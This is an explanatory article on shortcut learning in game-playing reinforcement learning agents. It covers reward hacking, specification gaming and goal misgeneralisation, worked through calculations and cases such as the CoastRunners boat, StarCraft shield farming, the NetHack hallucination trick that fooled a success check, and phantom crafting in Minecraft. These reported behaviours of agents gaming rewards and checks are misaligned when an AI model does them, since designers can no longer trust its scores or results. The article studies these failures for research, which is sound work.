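# Shortcut learning in game-playing agents

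## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to take a shortcut?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to succeed at a task in a simpler way than their designers intended. For example, a program that earns points for getting past enemies may learn to jump over all of them and reach a high score without learning to fight. This matters because researchers use games to test ability, and a score no longer measures a skill if an agent can score well without it. Games are useful tests partly because they take few resources to simulate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, also points out that game makers have often spent years tuning their games to draw skill out of human players.

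### Policy, reward and score

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent observes the game, often as the pixels on the screen, and picks an action, such as left, right, jump or strike, from a fixed set called its action space. The game then advances and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes, and today it is usually a neural network. Training changes the policy a little at a time to raise the total reward over a run.

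Someone has to choose the agent's reward. In Atari games, which supply the most widely used benchmark, the reward is conventionally the game's own score. A person playing a racing game understands that winning matters more than collecting bonus points along the track, but the agent's only measure of success is the score. The agent also starts without knowing how the makers expected people to play. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this ignorance as useful for finding bugs. An agent in that study quickly learned to walk through a wall that lacked its collision mesh, the invisible surface that makes a wall solid.

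### Good results under the training conditions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts, though it deals mainly with image and language systems. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails under more demanding testing conditions. In one example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Either one was enough to classify every training picture, so the network could not have learned from the training data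 that shape was the intended criterion.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which examples they solve. Only some rules solve the training examples. Some of those fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on examples that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution data). The intended solution works on all three kinds of examples.

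In games, the decision rule is the policy, and a new example from the same source is another run of the same game. The harder test is a modified version of the game, which game benchmarks have mostly left out. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that researchers commonly train and evaluate an agent in the identical game, which masks reliance on shortcuts.

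Whether a policy fails under changed conditions depends on which change the tester makes. An agent that jumps over enemies will cope with enemies of another colour if its policy ignores colour, but not with a ceiling too low for jumping. The tester also has to specify the intended solution. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is subjective, although people often have firm expectations. For a game, it seems best to explicitly include the designers' intention in the definition. A shortcut is a way of succeeding under the training conditions without the skill the designers meant the task to require. Failure under changed conditions is then evidence that the skill is missing.

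### Affordances, intended and unintended

An agent can only take a shortcut that the game allows. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word affordance in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. An affordance depends on the animal as well as the environment, so a flight of steps affords climbing to an adult but not to a crawling infant. In a game, a ladder affords climbing and a platform affords standing. People recognize these uses at a glance and rely on them heavily. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) reports that when the objects in a simple game were disguised to hide what they were for, players took 4.7 minutes on average to finish and died 10.7 times, significantly worse than in the original game. An agent that learns from scratch starts without these expectations. It finds out by trial what each thing allows, and nothing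 in that process separates the uses the designers planned from the uses they overlooked.

An affordance is unintended when the designers did not foresee it or did not want it. Some come from carelessness, as with the wall that was not solid. But careful designers create them too, because every ability they give a character can combine with every feature of the level. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a study of computer-controlled adversaries, points out that even designers struggle to anticipate these combinations in a sufficiently complex game. In one of its experiments, an adversary with a new ability crossed lava to escape the player's close-range attacks.

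An agent can use a game mechanic its designers didn't intend without taking a shortcut. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents had to land a block on a spire without climbing onto any platform, and the strongest vertical throw fell short. Six agents discovered that throwing the block in mid-jump carries it much higher, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed. The trick met the goal as the designers had set it and took some skill to find, so it is hard to see what the agents avoided.

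### Action, cue and score shortcuts

Shortcuts can differ in what they let the agent do without. This section names these differences for convenience, but the names are not established terms.

An action shortcut is a move that lets the agent avoid the hard part of the game, as when a program playing Tetris learned to pause the game so that it could not lose. An agent using a cue shortcut still faces the hard part but relies on the wrong signal. In Pong, for example, agents have learned to position their paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of by the ball. An agent using a score shortcut collects points without making progress. The standard example is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

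Blüml and colleagues describe shortcut learning as selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons. This description fits the cue shortcut exactly, because the Pong agent returns the ball and a spectator would see only good play. It fits action and score shortcuts less well, because pausing Tetris and circling a lagoon are plainly the wrong actions. Anyone who watches a recording will notice them, whereas exposing a cue shortcut generally takes an experiment. Someone who reads only the score will miss all three kinds.

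### A corridor of ten enemies

A constructed example makes the arithmetic of an action shortcut visible. Nobody trained this agent, and the probabilities in it are assumptions.

Ten enemies stand in a line in a corridor. The agent gets one attempt at each, and a failed attempt ends the run. Its score is the number of enemies it has passed. The agent can move left, move right, jump or strike. A single jump gets it past an enemy 95% of the time. It can also fight by moving left to draw back, moving right to close in, and then striking, which defeats the enemy 90% of the time. The designers built the corridor to teach fighting. They included the jump for crossing gaps elsewhere in the game and did not notice that it also clears enemies.

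Write p for the chance of getting past one enemy, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. The agent scores at least 1 with probability p, at least 2 with probability p², and at least k with probability pᵏ. The expected score is the sum of these probabilities:

E = p + p² + … + p¹⁰ = p(1 − p¹⁰) / (1 − p)

For an agent that only jumps, p is 0.95 and p¹⁰ is about 0.599, so E = 0.95 × 0.401 / 0.05, or 7.62. For an agent that only fights, p is 0.90 and p¹⁰ is about 0.349, so E = 0.90 × 0.651 / 0.10, or 5.86. The jumper gets through the corridor in about 60% of runs and the fighter in about 35%. Over ten enemies, an advantage of five percentage points per enemy gives the jumper an expected lead of 1.76 points, even though it cannot fight.

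In the corridor example, jumping is wrong only because we stipulated that fighting was the point. If the designers had only wanted an agent that reaches the far end, jumping would be better play. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares two real cases. One is Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised experts and proved pivotal in the game. The other is a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. The paper places such novel solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and says there is no objective way to tell them apart.

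### Where reward hacking comes in

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped make the problem a research topic, stresses that from the agent's perspective an exploit is part of how the environment works rather than a bug, and is as valid a strategy as any other.

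*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) later made the idea precise by separating the true reward, which expresses what the designer cares about, from the proxy reward that training actually maximises. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Suppose that in the corridor the proxy is the number of enemies passed and the true reward is the number defeated. This proxy is hackable, because moving from the fighter to the jumper raises the proxy from 5.86 to 7.62 and lowers the true reward from 5.86 to zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant.

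Their condition describes a pair of rewards, whereas *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a criterion for judging a particular policy against a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. With the fighter as the base policy, the proxy looks flawless because the fighter defeats every enemy it passes. The jumper then counts as hacking the proxy. This criterion seems closer to how designers miss the problem in practice. They check the score against the kind of play they have in mind, and the score works for that kind of play.

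Both action shortcuts and score shortcuts are reward hacking by these standards. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the environment is so loosely constrained that the agent can bypass the challenge. Score shortcuts mostly belong to the first group and action shortcuts mostly to the second. Dharna and colleagues add that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. For example, the corridor's designers could fix it by rewarding only defeated enemies, which changes the reward, or by lowering the ceiling, which changes the environment.

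A cue shortcut differs from a reward hack. During training, the Pong agent returns the ball, which is what its designers wanted and rewarded, so the proxy reward and the true reward agree.

### Where goal misgeneralisation comes in

An agent that relies on a wrong cue can fail in two ways when conditions change. It may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue something else, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this as earning low reward in a new environment because the agent continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward from the one that trained it. In the paper's best-known example, an agent learned to play the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran to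 the end and often skipped the coin.

"Appears to optimise" is vague, and Langosco and colleagues offer a way to tighten it. Take the path τ that the policy traces through the new environment, and ask how probable that path is on two hypotheses. On one, the policy is pursuing some reward function R. On the other it is what they call a device, a policy that optimises nothing. Averaging over the candidate reward functions, each with a prior weight η(R), gives

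p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

and a similar average over devices gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average the larger of the two. The definition therefore makes no claim about an inner wish or plan. It asks only whether a goal explains the behaviour better than the lack of one.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the same agent showed both forms of failure. Training rewarded the agent only for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know in advance, and gave it a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles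 as well as before but followed its partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties. The distinction matters in practice because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, making an agent more competent may fix the first failure and worsen the second.

Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could learn the task with a little tuning, much faster than from scratch. This requirement excludes the corridor jumper. Under a low ceiling it would run into the first enemy and stop, and if it has never practised the strike sequence, it has no fighting skill to misdirect toward a different goal.

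The distinction between goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking depends on what counts as part of the specification. Shah and colleagues say that reward hacking requires a flawed specification, while goal misgeneralisation can happen even with a correct one. In CoinRun the reward was correct, because the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. But Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. By their definition, a designer who puts the coin at the right-hand end of every level has specified the task badly, and the agent that runs past the coin is gaming the specification.

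## Which shortcuts have agents found in games?

Most of the evidence about shortcuts in games is single cases that surprised the experimenters. Dharna and colleagues published 26 accounts of such surprises in August 2026, drawn from the work of over 100 researchers. Some of the accounts aren't about games, and some describe successes rather than failures. Sixteen are new, mostly told by the scientists who did the work, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts.

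We can't estimate from such a collection how often agents take shortcuts. Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories in which an AI system had surprised its creators, and they wrote directly to researchers who they thought might have a good one. Researchers whose agents learned to play as intended had no reason to write in. The collection therefore includes only a hand-picked portion of the agents that found exploits, and it lacks the total number of agents trained, which we would need to calculate a rate. It probably also favours exploits that look odd on a recording over cue shortcuts like the one in Pong.

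The cases in Dharna and colleagues' paper show that the exploits happened and that similar ones appeared under quite different training methods, so the problem does not lie in one algorithm. For example, a simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning slid along on its hips instead of walking, and an evolutionary algorithm had earlier produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet. Dharna and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than these cases support, that creativity, and even mischief, are the rule for AI agents.

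### Points that come back

The best-known case is the boat in the game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon. Researchers at OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, which reappear after a while. The agent timed each lap of the lagoon to reach three targets just after they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

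The researchers also reported that circling earned more points than a boat could earn by completing the course normally. This seems more important than the 20%. Suppose one lap of the lagoon earns c points and takes t seconds. Over an episode of T seconds, circling earns about cT/t points, which keeps growing with T, whereas a boat that drives forward passes each target a limited number of times and then finishes. If the episode is long enough, the highest-scoring policy is to circle instead of race, and further training will only improve the circling.

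Dharna and colleagues suggest that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had lacked the lagoon or if its targets had been placed slightly differently.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a similar loop in an Atari pinball game. Players are supposed to keep the ball in play with the flippers, but the agent got the ball close to a high-scoring switch and nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch again and again. Nudging is a normal move in pinball, and the agent nudged gently enough to avoid a tilt, the penalty for shaking the table too hard. The researchers found the trick with heat maps that mark which parts of the screen influence the network's choices.

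Sometimes the designer creates the loop while trying to help the agent. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which thousands of actions can pass before anything worth rewarding happens. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent soon went outdoors, but then it stayed in one part of the first town. Animated water, flowers and people walking about there kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying than by travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This is a first-hand anecdote, but the mechanism is well known. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing at random, which researchers call the noisy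 TV problem.

### Shields that regrow

The evidence is better for a case in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of 14 small battles. A separate learning agent controls each friendly unit and observes only what is within that unit's sight range, while the game's built-in computer player controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but by default agents are rewarded for damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning. Some enemies are Protoss, a faction whose units have shields. A shield absorbs damage before the unit loses health, and it can regrow if the unit takes no new damage.

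Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could have finished off Protoss units, they waited for the units' shields to recover, attacked again, and repeated the cycle. The agents were rewarded for damage, so each regrown shield let them earn more reward.

That account is a recollection, but a second group saw the same behaviour and published the training curve. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces the training method MA-Trace and tests it on the SMAC battles. In one battle, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The designers intended the Stalkers to learn kiting, which means shooting, retreating while the enemy chases, and shooting again. Samvelyan and colleagues describe kiting as the only way to win, and it takes at least 100 time steps.

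In the only SMAC battle that MA-Trace failed to master, its agents were winning almost every time after a short period of training. Then the average reward per battle rose quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers attributed the change to agents keeping enemies alive to continue damaging their shields.

The curve shows that these agents had already learned to win before continued training on the same reward made them worse at it. Inability to do the task therefore can't explain why they scored well without doing it. A plot of the reward alone would have shown steady improvement.

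The time limit may explain why the win rate became unstable instead of falling to zero. SMAC counts a battle that runs out of time as a defeat, but a win still earns a bonus. Agents therefore get the most reward by damaging the shields for as long as possible and then killing every enemy just before time runs out. If they are slightly late, they lose the battle.

It is unclear whether the shield exploit has been fixed. Dharna and colleagues write that it was patched but do not explain how, and the MA-Trace researchers encountered it more than two years after the benchmark came out. The patch may have been incomplete or missing from the version they used. SMAC also offers a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing for damage, but the MA-Trace researchers found that learning from wins and losses alone is prohibitively hard in most of the battles. The damage reward exists to give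 agents the signs of progress they need before they can win.

The same experiments produced an unexpected strategy that is harder to classify. The SMAC battle "corridor" sets six Zealots against 24 weaker enemies. Samvelyan and colleagues intended the Zealots to block a narrow passage so that the enemies could not attack from several sides. The MA-Trace agents instead sacrificed one or two Zealots to draw most of the enemies away. The others hid in a corner, waited for the enemies to move to the far side of the map, and attacked them from behind.

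This tactic wins the battle and takes coordination and good timing, but it depends on an opponent that stops and waits, whereas a human opponent might search for the missing units. It is a shortcut if the designers wanted to teach agents to hold a passage, but not if they wanted agents to work together to beat the built-in player. The second reading seems fairer because the stated aim of SMAC is to maximise the win rate.

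### Dying on purpose and staying put

Losing a life matters to an agent only through its effect on the reward, and sometimes dying pays.

A public list of specification gaming examples kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, includes an agent for the Atari game Road Runner that killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. The entry refers to *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), which examines whether human oversight can stop an agent from making unacceptable mistakes while it learns. In the paper's Road Runner experiment, any death on the first level counted as such a mistake.

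For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down version of the game. Whenever the agent was about to do something fatal, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, which then took over the supervision. Deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Those numbers measure how well the supervision prevented all deaths, not how often the agent died on purpose. Saunders and colleagues remark that their unsupervised agents never became good enough to learn to avoid these deaths, although they had an incentive to, so most of the deaths presumably came from lack of skill.

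The researchers also tried a penalty without blocking. They set it higher than the best total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so dying could never be worthwhile. The rate of deaths dropped but did not seem to approach zero. Blocking worked better, though it did not stop every death in Road Runner, because the agent encountered situations the classifier misjudged.

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks while being chased by enemies. According to the games site Kotaku, an agent trained by Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter found a way of moving that made enemies follow it over the edge. The fall killed the agent too, but it earned points and an extra life, so the agent kept doing it for the rest of the session. The extra life is supposed to reward good play, but here it replaced the life the agent had lost in the fall and let it jump again.

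Other agents protect a score by keeping the game from advancing. For example, Kotaku reports that a program Tom Murphy built to play Nintendo games paused Tetris just before the last piece.

In the NetHack Challenge at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going further down. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987 in which the player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface, which players call Ascension. This takes exploration, long-term planning and careful use of food and equipment, and agents manage it so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for Ascension alone. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game's score, which also rises when they kill monsters, collect gold and reach deeper levels.

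Dharna and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Camping fits that description, but it differs from circling a lagoon because nothing suggests that the camping agents could have ascended if the score had been better designed. Deeper levels are more dangerous, and a weak player who wants to survive may do well to stay near the entrance. A reward that forced these agents downwards might only have made them die sooner. Still, the score did not show how far they were from the goal of the game, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to compare agents. Dharna and colleagues don't say how many agents camped, and they don't propose a fix.

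### Faults in the simulator

In all these cases the game worked as its programmers intended, even if the reward did not. Agents also exploit bugs in the software, as the agent in the first section's game-testing study did when it walked through a wall. The Q*bert agent found a bug at the end of the first level that made the blocks flash and the score climb towards a million. An agent for Sonic the Hedgehog, trained to raise its score and finish levels quickly, passed through walls in the underwater zones. Kotaku reports both cases and adds that human players have since reproduced the Q*bert bug using software tools.

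Agents found a series of shortcuts in a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020). The experiment put a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders got a head start and earned reward for staying hidden, while the seekers earned reward for finding them. The researchers hoped that competition would drive the teams to invent increasingly clever ways of using the objects.

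In the earliest version of the hide-and-seek game, the playground had no boundary. The hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran backwards forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The teams then began to compete as intended. Hiders used blocks to close off the entrances to rooms, and seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls.

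Later the seekers learned to surf on boxes. A seeker brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move itself and the box together. The hiders also exploited a fault in the simulator by pushing ramps into a corner at the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

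The box-surfing seekers did find the hiders, and the hiders who disposed of the ramps did stay hidden. The rewards matched the goals of the game, so improving them would not have helped much. The researchers had left out an unstated rule that players should use the objects as people would. Baker and colleagues commented that agents often exploit an environment in ways its builders did not intend. Their account of box surfing includes no fix. It is hard to call surfing an easy solution, since the agents discovered it only after several rounds of more ordinary strategies, but it let them get past a fort without learning any of the skills the fort was meant to require.

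Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's creators, recalls that agents in early experiments learned to win battles by handing their units over to the computer player built into StarCraft II. The researchers had trained the agents without the reward for damage. As the rewards rose, the team assumed the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area in which the agents controlled them. Beyond that boundary, the built-in player took over, and it was rather good at the game and won the battles. The researchers then changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

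This case resembles the corridor of ten enemies because a simple movement, available to the agents in every battle, made it unnecessary to learn the difficult skill. However, these agents did not jump past enemies, and the agent that does so in the corridor example is still hypothetical.

The case also shows why a better reward does not remove every shortcut. Rewarding only victory would have stopped agents from farming shields, because damage would have earned nothing. But it did not stop units from running away, since the battle they left still ended in a win. Dharna and colleagues place the runaway units after the patch for shield farming, while Foerster places them in the first experiments without the damage reward. The two accounts would be consistent if dropping that reward was itself the patch, but neither Foerster nor Dharna and colleagues say so.

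The published version of SMAC prevents another shortcut in which the built-in player acts for the agents. An idle StarCraft II unit normally fights back when attacked, even without an order, so an agent could have earned some reward for damage by standing still. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the friendly units with copies that do not respond on their own, and left the enemy units unchanged.

### Faults in the check for success

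A program usually checks whether the agent has succeeded, and it can be wrong even when the game is working properly. In a second NetHack example, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Reaching the Oracle should require fighting, finding a route and surviving for a long time, and earlier methods had often failed. The researchers used reinforcement learning with an additional reward based on a language model's judgements of what counts as progress.

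A program recorded an agent playing NetHack as reaching the Oracle in 40% of its attempts. The researchers found that the agent was spending its time on the first level, hunting for a monster called the yellow mold. Killing and eating one made the agent's character hallucinate, which changes the appearance of every monster on the screen at random at each step. A monster next to the agent would often eventually look like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success because it checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was beside the agent.

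A little arithmetic shows why waiting was enough. Suppose a hallucinated monster is equally likely to take any of n appearances at each step. The chance that it has looked like the Oracle at least once after t steps is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

If n is 400, a figure assumed for illustration, the chance passes one half after 277 steps. An agent that can keep a monster beside it and survive that long does not need to know the way to the Oracle. Several monsters would shorten the wait.

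Hallucination and eating monsters are both ordinary parts of NetHack. The mistake was in the check, which relied on what was on the screen rather than what was in the dungeon. Checking the character's real identity, or the level the agent was on, would have revealed the difference. Dharna and colleagues do not mention how the researchers dealt with the problem.

The researchers report that earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this exploit. They suspected that their additional reward had made the agent explore more thoroughly and so encounter rarer features of the game. If so, a benchmark may have no known exploits only because nobody has yet tested a strong enough agent on it. But this is speculation from one case. It would be better to train agents with and without the additional reward and count how many discover the mold.

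OpenAI's Minecraft agent found another mismatch between whether an item appears and whether it exists. Minecraft players gather materials and make tools from them, which they need to gather better materials. A person needs about ten minutes of continuous play to obtain a diamond. An agent that presses keys at random is extremely unlikely to obtain one, so Baker and colleagues (2022) first taught their agent to imitate people.

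In this method, called Video Pre-Training (VPT), the researchers first recorded a small number of people playing, along with their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer which action led from one frame to the next. With that network, they labelled a huge collection of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained the agent to copy the labelled actions. Finally, they continued the training with reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for obtaining particular items.

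The agent could collect this reward without crafting anything. If it clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory before the game had filled in the crafting grid, the item appeared in the inventory and the reward program counted it. But the agent had used no materials, the game did not register that anything had been crafted, and the agent could not use the item. Dharna and colleagues call this phantom crafting.

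Getting the reward this way later held the agent back, because a Minecraft player needs a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe and a phantom table doesn't work for that. Baker and colleagues thought this was the main reason an agent trained directly from the general VPT model failed to learn even the steps leading up to a pickaxe.

A second version of the agent avoided the problem. It had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, in which people repeatedly gather wood, build a real crafting table and make simple tools. According to the researchers, it therefore started with stronger habits of crafting properly and was less likely to learn phantom crafting. Once it could make real tools often enough, it could also earn the larger rewards that depend on them. If it then came across phantom crafting, using the trick would have brought a small immediate reward but forfeited those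 larger ones.

The explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the two versions differed in what they had learned from people overall, not just in their crafting habits. A more direct test would be to give the general model extra practice at making tables and see whether phantom crafting disappeared.

If the explanation is correct, the remedy worked because an agent earns more reward over a whole game by making real tools than by collecting phantom items. The agent only had to get past the early stage, when it could not yet make use of a real table. In CoastRunners, by contrast, a boat that could race still scored more by circling in the lagoon, so an agent that had first learned from human racers might well have gone back to circling.

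### Fireballs in a learned model of Doom

The environment can be a neural network. Researchers sometimes train one to predict how a game will respond to each action, then let an agent practise against the predictions, which can be faster and take less computing power than running the game. Any mistakes the network makes become part of the environment the agent learns in.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, and a second predicted how those numbers would change. A third, much smaller network chose the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained this third network entirely in the game as the other two predicted it, using an evolutionary algorithm that keeps and varies the settings that score best.

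The agent did well in this imitation of the game, but in some early runs it had found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. No movement has this effect in the real Doom, where the player is supposed to see a fireball coming and get out of its path. The agent had instead learned which movements would cause errors in the predicting network.

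Ha and Schmidhuber thought they had made it easier for the agent to exploit the predicting network's errors by giving it the network's internal state as well as its picture of the game, which they compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Their other explanation was that the network had learned from a limited sample of play, and its predictions were least reliable in situations unlike those in the sample. An agent that searches for high scores will tend to visit such situations if the errors there favour it.

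This shortcut is easier to expose than most because researchers can compare the policy's scores in the model and the real game. A policy that depends on vanishing fireballs will score well in the model and badly in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber addressed the problem by making the model's predictions more random, so that a movement that made a fireball vanish once would not reliably do so again.

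## Why does training settle on the shortcut?

Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and a simple move usually earns reward long before a difficult one does. We can calculate how much sooner using the corridor of ten enemies.

### The first push

Suppose an untrained agent picks one of its four actions at random at each step. When it meets an enemy, it jumps with probability 1/4. To fight, it has to move left, move right and strike in that order, which has probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. To simplify the calculation, we treat jumping, the full fighting sequence and everything else as three options. We consider a single enemy, with a reward of 1 for getting past it and 0 for failing. A jump earns 0.95 on average, a fight earns 0.90, and we assume everything else earns nothing.

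A softmax policy keeps a number for each option and makes the option's probability proportional to e raised to that number. Policy gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust the numbers in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For a simple choice like this one, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the change in each option's number as proportional to

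p(r − r̄)

The push on an option is p(r − r̄), where p is the option's current probability, r is its average reward, and r̄ is the average reward over everything the agent currently does. The push is positive for options that earn more than the average and negative for those that earn less. An option the agent rarely tries gets a weak push, however good it is.

At the start, r̄ is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.0156 × 0.90, or about 0.25.

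| Option | Probability | Average reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1/4 | 0.95 | +0.175 |
| Left, right, strike | 1/64 | 0.90 | +0.010 |
| Anything else | 47/64 | 0 | −0.185 |

The jump's push is about 17 times the strike's, almost entirely because the jump is 16 times as likely. Its greater reliability adds very little, since the jump's push would still be about 15 times as large if fighting never failed.

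### How the agent unlearns the harder skill

Jumping earns more than fighting, so the average reward, r̄, rises as the agent jumps more often. As r̄ rises, updates raise the number for fighting by less. Fighting still works nine times out of ten, but once r̄ exceeds 0.90, fighting earns less than the average, so each update lowers its number.

The probability of fighting starts to fall before its number does, because the three probabilities must sum to one and the jump's number grows faster. If we follow the gradient in very small steps, the probability of fighting rises from 1.6% to a peak of about 1.9%, when the agent is jumping roughly half the time, and falls to about 0.9% by the time r̄ reaches 0.90.

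In the corridor, the jump earns the most reward, so even perfect training would end there. When the intended skill earns more than the shortcut, Mei and colleagues prove that a softmax policy following the exact gradient eventually reaches the best option, but it can take a very long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three options that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent starts by choosing the best option 1% of the time, the second-best 5% and the worst 94%. Training first drives it towards the second-best option, and it then needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. When Mei and colleagues swapped the two small starting probabilities, training reached the best option quickly. A fivefold head start for the second-best option was therefore enough to cause the delay, and the jump in the corridor has a sixteenfold head start.

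Mei and Osband call the mechanism self-trapping. The agent's remaining mistakes lower the average reward, r̄, which puts the second-best option above average. Because the agent chooses that option nearly all the time, its number grows at almost full speed, while the best option's number grows slowly because the agent rarely chooses it. Suppose fighting succeeds 99% of the time in a corridor and is therefore the better choice, but the agent already jumps almost every time. Under their condition, fighting would gain on jumping only if the agent fought about 12 times as often as it did anything useless.

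### What the calculation leaves out

The real agent makes three separate choices to complete a fighting sequence, and the same left and right moves also appear in many failed attempts. Learning part of the sequence could make the rest easier to find, or the failures could teach the agent to avoid the first move. The calculation also covers only one enemy at a time, but in the full corridor, getting past an early enemy gives the agent a chance to score on later ones.

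The formula describes the average update, but an agent learns from a limited sample of play. A random agent must meet about four enemies on average to make its first successful jump and about 71 to have its first successful fight. By then the policy has changed. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that an algorithm that commits too quickly to the actions it happens to sample has a positive probability of repeating a worse action forever.

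A neural network also uses the same internal settings in different situations. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied a very small case with two situations, two actions and one shared setting that made an action more likely in both situations. The agent had to take a different action in each. From more than half of the starting points with low performance in both, it improved in one situation while stalling or getting worse in the other. The effect went away without the shared setting. It also went away when the training data came from uniformly random actions instead of the agent's own policy, because a policy collects little data about actions it rarely tries.

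Schaul and colleagues' agent eventually learned both responses, because only the correct action earned reward. But an agent that learns to jump over gaps elsewhere in the game may become more likely to jump at enemies in the corridor too, and because that jump also earns reward, nothing later corrects the habit. This is an inference from their result, which they did not test in such a game.

### When the reward comes late

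A fight takes three moves and a jump takes one. Many algorithms discount later rewards, so a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. With a discount of 1% per move, a fight is worth 0.90 × 0.99², or about 0.88, compared with 0.95 for a jump. This reduction is small, but it grows with the length of the sequence. Long delays also make it harder to work out which action earned the reward.

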